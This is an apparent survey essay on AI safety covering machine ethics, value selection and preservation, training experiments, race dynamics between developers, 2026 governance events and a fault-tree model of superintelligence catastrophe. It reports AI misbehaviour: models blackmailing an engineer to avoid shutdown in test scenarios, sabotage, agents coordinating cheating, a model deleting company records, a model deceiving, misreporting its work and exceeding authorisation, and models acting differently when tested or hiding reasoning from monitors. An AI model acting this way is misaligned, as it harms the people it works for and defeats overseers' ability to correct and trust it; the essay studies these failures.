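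Brundage, in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argues that giving a machine values cannot guarantee that it will behave ethically. One reason is that people disagree about which moral theory is right, and the theories conflict in hard cases, so a machine that follows one faithfully will sometimes do what followers of another consider wrong. In some dilemmas every option sacrifices something important.

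Brundage's next reason is that machines have limited computing power. A machine that chose actions by their consequences would have to trace those consequences, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly as it looks further ahead. With ten options at each step, looking ten steps ahead means comparing ten billion sequences. The machine therefore has to take short cuts, which can cause it to miss important consequences.

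The world is also too complicated to predict. More computing power doesn't help a machine that lacks information, or one whose actions change how people behave.

Finally, Brundage argues that even a complete technical solution wouldn't ensure good outcomes for society. Some developers might leave ethics out of their machines, and even machines that each behaved impeccably could put millions of people out of work.

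These are good arguments that machine ethics can't guarantee ethical behaviour, but they don't show that it is useless. Brundage accepts that it may make such behaviour more likely in some situations, and someone who wanted only that could agree with all of these arguments.

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in the same position. On his view, a machine that calculates what anyone should do is therefore answering the wrong question. He may well be right about morality, but his objection matters less for safety, because we would still survive if a machine only imitated moral behaviour, provided it did so reliably.

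Yampolskiy and Fox complain that most papers in the field argue over which school of ethics to put into machines, and that this has brought no real progress. They want machines that are inherently stable and safe, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than machines that deliberate about right and wrong and reach uncertain conclusions. They call the discipline that would build the safe machines AI safety engineering.

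They also reject the "moral Turing test", which a machine passes by successfully predicting people's answers to moral questions. The test measures how well the machine predicts, not whether it is motivated to act on moral principles, so a good con artist could also pass it.

That criticism is important, but their alternative still raises philosophical questions. Yampolskiy and Fox base their engineering on "maximizing for what humans value", so the engineers have to work out what that is and whose values count when people disagree. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues are more positive about the field. They find good initial reasons to pursue it, along with risks that need managing. One obvious risk is that a machine able to identify the best action can also identify the worst, and someone could alter it to choose that instead.

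### Raising an AGI

Goertzel and Pitt gave up on a guarantee from the start. They thought no method could ensure that an AGI would be friendly, so they looked for ways to make friendliness significantly more likely than not. Their nine proposals were to:

1. build in the ability to acquire ethical knowledge
2. give the AGI rich ethical instruction and interaction, suited to its stage of development
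3. develop a stable, hierarchical system of goals
4. keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved
5. link the AGI tightly to the "global brain" of networked people and computers
6. encourage people with different viewpoints to build consensus
7. create a mutually supportive community of AGIs
8. advance the theory of AGI ethics alongside the software
9. develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

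The first, second and fourth proposals matter most. Teaching works on children partly because they already want approval and are upset by other people's pain. A machine without such dispositions may learn only what its teachers like to hear from the same lessons. The second proposal therefore depends on the first, which nobody knew how to carry out in 2014. Slow early growth is useful even if the teaching goes badly, because it gives people time to notice.

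Stable goals help only if they are good, since stability also preserves bad ones. A community of AGIs could correct its members if they had different faults, but copies of one model would probably have the same ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face supported one another and used their message board to coordinate cheating. The ninth proposal rests on a worry that people who cared little about ethics would rush ahead once the technology made it easy. It helps only if the people who reach AGI sooner are more careful, and it is hard to reconcile with the advice to go slowly. The proposed links to a global brain and the search for consensus are too vague to rely on.

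### Whose values?

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed an answer he called coherent extrapolated volition. It starts from the fact that people often want the wrong thing, judged by their own standards. In his example, Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew that, he would ask for box B, so a helper who cares about him should give him box B.

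Yudkowsky extended this to humanity. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Stopping an action would require less agreement than taking it. He hoped this would leave room for moral progress and keep programmers from imposing their own values. Rival groups would also have less reason to fight over the machine, since in theory it would do the same thing whoever built it.

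Nobody knows whether people's wishes would converge. If they didn't, the machine would do very little, which may be safe but is inadequate as a plan for the future. The result could also depend on how those wishes are extrapolated. Two people who learn the same facts in a different order can end up with different convictions, and "the people we wish we were" means something different to a monk and a soldier. Someone also has to decide whether the wishes of future generations or animals count. Yampolskiy's objection that such a machine would serve an improved humanity that doesn't exist applies here too.

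Some people still find extrapolated volition useful for comparing values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) compared the extrapolated volition of the model Claude 3 Opus with that of a median human. He thought it would be a close call but that he would probably pick Claude's. This is an informed impression of the model's character from an employee of the company that made it. Nobody can calculate either volition, and Hubinger remained very worried about the alignment of future models.

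In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed a less ambitious aim. He argued that developers don't have to discover the true morality, which people would dispute anyway. They need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept on reflection. He considered three ways to find them:

- Look for principles that many moral traditions already support for their own reasons, such as human rights.
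- Ask which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs.
- Combine people's actual views by voting or discussion.

Gabriel's approach is easier to check than Yudkowsky's, because at least some of it involves asking people who exist. It has its own difficulties. Principles that nearly everyone accepts may be too general to settle a hard case, and voting may not produce a stable answer. Suppose three equally large groups rank liberty, welfare and tradition:

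| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Liberty | Welfare | Tradition |
| B | Welfare | Tradition | Liberty |
| C | Tradition | Liberty | Welfare |

Two groups out of three prefer liberty to welfare, two prefer welfare to tradition, and two prefer tradition to liberty. Whichever principle the machine followed, a majority would prefer another one.

In practice, developers choose the values they want a model to have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and takes precedence over its other guidance and training. Several Claude models contributed to it. The company admits that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. In *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), Anthropic accepts that no document can anticipate every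 value a model might express. Its analysis of 300,000 conversations found that the values Claude expresses vary between models and between languages.

The choice of values matters more if people let AI systems make important decisions for them, which some commentators call "handoverism". The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that most AI companies know the public doesn't want this but have no better plan, and talk vaguely about doing something democratic. Jan Leike of Anthropic has rejected handing over control, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI also wants people to keep it. Barak's proposal would require limiting the pace of progress, but he doesn't know how to set that limit.

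### Would good laws be enough?

Robin Hanson thinks this discussion gives values too much importance. We trade peacefully with strangers without knowing what they ultimately want, because we share laws for settling disputes. In a 2009 passage that Yampolskiy and Fox quote, he says that if robots get what they want mainly by trade, "you shouldn't much care what exactly they want". Once robots become far more capable than people, we would mostly need them to respect our property rights. He thinks we could have a long and prosperous future if they used the same law among themselves as they used with us.

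Chalmers replied that a machine much more powerful than we are, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey our laws. Its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. Yampolskiy and Fox explain that the usual incentives would fail because such a machine could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and wouldn't need anything people could offer in return for good behaviour.

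Hanson's best point is that the machines might need the law themselves. If seizing human property weakened everyone's property rights, machines that owned property would have a reason to object. But the powerful can often make an exception, as European settlers did when they kept property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived on it.

The reply to Hanson is strongest in the case of a single machine more powerful than any state. Hanson's view is more plausible for many machines of similar power, or for early ones that still need us. Yampolskiy and Fox accept that law and trade may be enough for machines of roughly human ability, at least if those machines have minds like ours.

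### Keeping the values

A machine with good values should want to keep them, for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal. Yampolskiy and Fox borrow an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. But a machine with slightly wrong values would also resist correction, which is why many researchers also want machines to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction.

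Wanting to keep a value doesn't guarantee success. Chalmers imagined a crisis in which a machine had to create a powerful successor at once to save the world, with no time to get its values right. Changes can also have effects that nobody foresaw. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its values intact. The chance that they survive the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold improvement, at 10% each, is:

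0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.61

That figure assumes that nobody ever notices and corrects a mistake, so people who checked each generation could do better.

Yampolskiy and Fox want a proof that a machine will keep human-friendly values no matter how often it improves itself. Chalmers regarded this as an ideal, and thought it optimistic to expect the first such machines to come from such a constrained method. A proof needs an exact statement of the values and a design that people can reason about, and the trained models of 2026 provide neither. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted its focus over the past year from fully understanding their mechanisms towards work that could help safety within about 18 months.

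### What training has achieved

Early writers often worried about how to state human values precisely enough for a machine. Language models learn a great deal about those values from human writing. They can explain in detail why blackmail is wrong, but some have still blackmailed people in tests.

The most useful evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studies fictional scenarios where a Claude model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it can threaten to expose. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

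The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of example responses, then measured how often it misbehaved across the three kinds of scenario:

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
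| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The training examples in the last row looked much less like the test, because a user had the dilemma and the model only gave advice. They also contained about a twenty-eighth as much text as those in the row above. Surprisingly, the model trained on them did better on a broader audit of its behaviour than the models trained on imitations of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

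The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Sonnet 4 was the same model that misbehaved 22% of the time, so it could already produce good moral reasoning when given the right text, but it didn't reliably act on that reasoning. In these scenarios, at least, it failed mostly because it didn't hold human values, not because it misunderstood them.

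Kutasov and colleagues suspected that when a model's safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned earlier about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. Misbehaviour was indeed more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at the blackmail test. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning.

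A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. The researchers found that models that remembered the document better tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had absorbed some of it. However, the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did this.

These experiments help explain how to instil values and, to a lesser extent, how to keep them, but they can't show which values are right. The documents described Anthropic's choices, and a developer with worse values could presumably use the same method. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that they worked mostly with smaller models, tested a limited range of situations, and can't rule out that Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action in a situation they didn't test.

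Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had also found that some training carried over badly, so the two accounts are compatible. Anthropic has used their better methods on every released model since Opus 4.5. One of those models, Opus 4.7, still deleted a real company's records during the cybersecurity tests of 2026.

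Some narrower fixes still work well in new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers could already measure all ten failures, whereas they have no benchmark for whether a model would use great power well.

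OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that tests are only proxies for a model's behaviour, because nobody can test it in every possible situation. A model that knows it is being tested might also behave better than usual, as in a treacherous turn. But in one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. These results are mildly reassuring about whether models respect warnings, but they concern ordinary work, where a model has little to gain by pretending.

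Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning to see why it behaved well, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. This is one reason the team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

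## Why might developers race ahead of safety?

Training a model to behave well, testing it and confining it all take time and computing power, so a developer who does these things thoroughly may lose to one who doesn't. Torres (2019), one of the philosophical articles in the McLean review, argued that an arms race between countries would almost certainly weaken the precautions people take while building an AGI. Torres thought such a race would be profoundly foolish, because a badly built AGI might kill everyone, including the people of the winning country.

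A race can be foolish for everyone together and still make sense to each developer who joins it:

1. Whoever builds AGI first gains far more than whoever comes second.
2. Precautions use up time and money that could go into getting there first.
3. No developer can be sure that its rivals will be equally careful.
4. Each developer therefore has a reason to take fewer precautions than it would if it were alone.

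Chalmers's West Point cadets reasoned this way about foreign powers, and people in the industry describe their own position similarly. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter is good evidence that people feel this pressure, but it doesn't show how much safety they give up because of it.

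### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. It has *n* teams and these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *m*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its machine first.
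- That machine succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals.

A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *m* is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions, because a team that drops every precaution adds only 1 to its score.

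Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They first considered teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. This resembles the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

These teams all choose the same *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. Winning is worth *s* to it, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. But if the team was going to win anyway, its machine is now more dangerous by ε:

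Gain: ε × *se*/*m*

Loss: ε × 1/*n*

Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which gives:

*s* = *m*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

In the model, teams choose less safety when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when skill matters less. For example, if enmity (*e*) is 1 and the importance of skill (*m*) is 2, two teams both choose complete safety, so there is no risk of disaster. With five teams, each chooses a safety level (*s*) of 0.4, and the risk is 60%.

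### How knowledge makes it worse

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not anyone else's. The same comparison of gains and losses gives:

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams and the same values of *e* and *m*, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. A team with a capability of 0.5 will win only a quarter of the time, so it is seldom exposed to the danger of its own machine, and it chooses a safety level of 0.25. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75 rather than complete safety, because its rival might have cut corners to catch up. The stronger of the two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

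If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, *d*, over the team in second place. The runner-up expects *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then roughly what it can expect from winning. The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which overtaking isn't worthwhile:

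*s* = *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

A leader with a small lead therefore has to be reckless. When *m* is at least as large as *e*, the overall risk of disaster is:

1 − *m*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*m* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*m*ⁿ)

For two teams this comes to 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12. The table gives the risk for two and five teams at two levels of enmity, always with *m* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
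|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its position must assume it might well win, in which case its own recklessness would hurt it. Weak teams that know their position lose that restraint, and leaders can see when a rival is close behind. When *e* = 1, the lead is too small for complete safety three times out of four with two teams and 31 times out of 32 with five.

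Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to some of these patterns. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity (*e*) and *m* are both low. For two teams with both values at 0.5, the risk is 0.67 with public knowledge and 0.78 with private knowledge. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. When *m* is 10 and *e* is 1, the risk is about 0.5% with five teams and 1.3% with two, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

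These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, only one team wins, so a weak team gains nothing by coming second. Each team chooses only once, so nobody can learn from a near miss, punish a reckless rival or lose customers after an accident. All teams dislike each other equally, whereas an American company might mind losing to a Chinese company more than to another American one. Safety only slows a team down, although customers might pay more for a machine they could trust. A team that learns it is behind can't merge with a rival or give up, so it can only respond by cutting corners on safety. The percentages are useful for comparing races, but they aren't forecasts.

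The warning about information is also limited to information about capability. In the model, teams can work out how careful their rivals are, but real developers often can't and may assume the worst. An inspector who confirmed that a rival was taking proper precautions could reduce the danger, even if a public ranking of everyone's capabilities increased it. Armstrong and colleagues recognised that secrecy can damage trust, and they wanted teams to build trust, share discoveries and merge.

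### When losers pay too

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2020) modelled the race as an all-pay contest, in which every competitor bears its costs whether or not it wins. Their model mainly addresses who chooses to compete, and they concluded that only the most competitive teams would take part and that there would probably never be very many of them. This looked doubtful at the time, since McLean and colleagues cite a 2017 count of 45 active AGI projects, but it looks more plausible now. In September 2026, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier.

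Naudé and Dimitri recommended taxing AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth $400 billion to the winner and that a serious attempt costs $15 billion. A team with a 5% chance of winning expects $20 billion, so it enters. If a tax takes 40% of the prize, that chance is worth only $12 billion, and the team stays out. A team with an even chance would still expect $120 billion, so it would stay in. The tax leaves fewer teams in the race, which lowers the risk in most versions of the 2013 model, but it doesn't make the teams most likely to win more careful. A country that imposed it alone might also just move the race abroad.

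They also proposed public procurement, in which governments buy AI that meets their requirements. This could reward cooperation and safety directly if the government was a big enough customer for developers to care.

A second prize, for a useful result short of AGI, makes losing less painful, so a team that is behind has less reason to gamble. But it also makes competing more attractive. Naudé and Dimitri found that such a prize would raise the chance of somebody reaching AGI, which would make public control more urgent.

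### Is it a race at all?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. People who believe they are in a race have less patience for the slow discussion and cooperation that safety requires, and the talk can start a real race. If one does start, developers may cut corners and countries may come into conflict. Even winning would be dangerous, because it could concentrate power in a few hands. They preferred to describe AI as something to develop for the benefit of all humanity.

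The "missile gap" of the late 1950s illustrates their worry. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built many more even though it had been ahead all along. Still, the label alone doesn't create a race, and avoiding it won't help if developers have the incentives described in the 2013 model.

Political leaders have mostly ignored this advice. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Alberto reports that Chinese leader Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's September call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook".

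*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons to expect the race to end badly, even for the winner. A country would race if it expected superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage. But if the advantage really was decisive, a rival that was about to lose the race would have a strong reason to attack first. A machine that could defeat a foreign army might also escape its owners' control, and a government that did control it might be too powerful for voters or courts to restrain.

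Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather pause if the other does, and races only because it fears the other won't, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Which dilemma they face depends on how bad they think a disaster would be. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a country, losing is worth 0, and a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each. There is a 20% chance of disaster if one country races and 30% if both do. If both race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning. A disaster costs each country *L*:

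| *L* | If the rival pauses: pause / race | If the rival races: pause / race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.6 | −0.2 / 0.05 | Race whatever the rival does |
| 2 | 0.5 / 0.4 | −0.4 / −0.25 | Do what the rival does |
| 4 | 0.5 / 0 | −0.8 / −0.85 | Pause whatever the rival does |

These numbers are also invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A country that could verify a rival's pause would pause too when *L* is 2, but verification alone wouldn't be enough when *L* is 1. Katzke and Futerman's argument will therefore persuade only leaders who believe in the danger, and Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax".

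The New Indian Express describes a similar model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one country can be ahead. That possibility adds a case called Subversion, where the leader pauses and the trailing country sprints to catch up. The column argues that Amodei assumes this case when he asks for export controls on chips. In the model, though, Subversion ends when the trailing country becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

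### Threatening to break a rival's machine

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that countries could stop each other from racing by threatening sabotage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that saw a rival bidding for dominance could interfere with its training runs through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. If every such bid would fail, no country would gain by making one. They thought the leading AI powers were already in this position.

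Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is less like nuclear deterrence than it seems. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an obvious attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when it may be unclear how close the rival is. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a successor AI looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A country may act too late if it waits for certainty, but acting early may start a war over a harmless project. Progress that comes mostly from better algorithms would be even harder to detect or bomb.

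Hendrycks and his co-authors agree with Katzke and Futerman that a country about to lose the race might attack. Katzke and Futerman see this as a reason to negotiate a halt, while Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat itself can hold countries back. The threat works only if everyone believes it and nobody misjudges how far a rival has got, which seems a lot to ask of governments that don't agree on whether the danger is real.

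### The case for a careful leader

Some developers think staying in front is the responsible choice, because if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, a careful company in the lead may be safer than a careless one. The 2013 model gives this some support, since under public information a leader's safety rises with its lead. A company that is far ahead can give up some of its lead to take precautions and still win.

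A careful company that joins the race also speeds it up. Suppose that if the careful company stays out, a careless one will certainly win, with a 30% chance of disaster. If the careful company joins, each has an even chance of winning. Competition raises the careless company's risk to 36%, and the careful one's is 10%, so the overall risk falls to 23%. But if the competition is fiercer and the risks are 45% and 20%, the overall risk rises to 32.5%, and the careful company should have stayed out. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth, and a company that wants to build AGI will be tempted to believe the first.

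Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests principles to help people tell whether racing to build a dangerous technology first is the best path or a "hubristic self-delusion". He asks which rules would be good for everyone in a similar position to follow. Even a careful leader would find this test hard to pass, because if every company that considers itself the most careful decides to race, most of them are wrong about themselves and the race speeds up for all of them.

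Amodei defends Anthropic on somewhat different grounds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says that his "Race to the Top" means showing that good practices are possible and giving rivals commercial reasons to copy them, rather than building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For example, when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

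Amodei admits that a company can encourage better practices at other companies more effectively when it leads, and that leading also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that it could encourage the better practices from second place. That reply seems right, because Amodei himself says the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but it leaves open how much weaker the method would be. That is an empirical question, and so far the evidence is mainly Amodei's own experience.

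According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

### What developers did in 2026

On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

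OpenAI held back a finished model despite having close rivals, although a simple reading of the race argument would have predicted a release. The model's faults were also bad for business, since few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. The assumption that safety only slows a developer down was therefore at least partly wrong here. It may hold better for dangers that customers don't notice, such as a hidden goal that would matter only in a much more capable system.

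OpenAI has also behaved more as the model predicts. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that an Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Testers then told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez also points to a 2025 change to OpenAI's safety framework that lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would publicly announce any such change. Even so, if several companies had the same rule, one careless release could lead all the others to loosen their requirements. Armstrong and colleagues described the same process, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to another team's last cut.

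Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months.

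The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long a six-week delay to one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only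 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so the two estimates aren't independent.

All of these delays are much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). But if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal, the delay could still be worthwhile, even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

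Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knows when it had meant to start training and will decide when it is ready. The company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay itself is probably real. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors don't punish caution, because a stock-index provider was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

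Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, it would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. This plan is sensible in a trust dilemma but much riskier if China would race regardless, since the pause would use up part of the American lead. Amodei continues to reject a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first.

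Companies could agree to slow down together, as Armstrong and colleagues suggested, but such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs consider the rival leaders' public support for Amodei's September essay part of an unlawful deal that would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to companies slowing down individually, but they say the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

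If the race argument is right, the plaintiffs object to coordinated slowdowns, which might work, while accepting slowdowns by individual companies, which competition discourages. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. In November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. That decision doesn't settle whether there was an agreement, and public statements of support may not amount to one.

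The suspicion behind the lawsuit is reasonable, because companies that agree to limit competition usually profit from it. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that heavy regulation would protect established companies from newcomers who can't afford to comply. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. It adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

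A court or a government could slow every company at once without needing them to agree. According to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, a group of nonprofits asked a California court on 12 November to halt the development and deployment of new models by all five companies until safety measures catch up. Such an order would remove each company's fear of losing to the other four, but it wouldn't bind developers in China.

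## How can a risk be managed before it has ever happened?

Every slowdown or safety rule burdens someone, and the people affected want to know how big the risk is. They can't estimate it by counting past catastrophes caused by superintelligence, because there haven't been any. Nuclear engineers faced a milder version of this problem, because some of the accidents they feared most had never happened. They broke each accident down into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a failed pump, and estimated how likely those were.

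Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied this method to the philosophers' scenarios. They accept that losing control to a machine would be new, but they think people can list the events leading to it, as they can for other technological disasters.

### From a story to a fault tree

A fault tree puts the disaster at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. All the events joined by an AND gate have to happen, while any one of those joined by an OR gate is enough.

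Barrett and Baum start from a familiar story. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence. It gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. In the tree, this requires six conditions, all joined by AND gates:

```
catastrophe
  |-- the machine gains a decisive advantage
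  |     |-- such a machine is possible
  |     |-- people create a seed AI
  |     |-- containment fails
  |
  |-- the machine acts unsafely
        |-- people fail to make its goals safe
        |-- it doesn't make its own goals safe
        |-- nobody deters it
```

Preventing any one of the six would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Three of them have branches of their own.

A seed AI could be an AGI, a system modelled partly on the human brain, or a specialist that is good at AI research but below human level at most other things. It could also be a full brain emulation, made by scanning a brain and running a digital model built from the scan. The systems that were helping to build their successors in 2026 are probably closest to the specialist.

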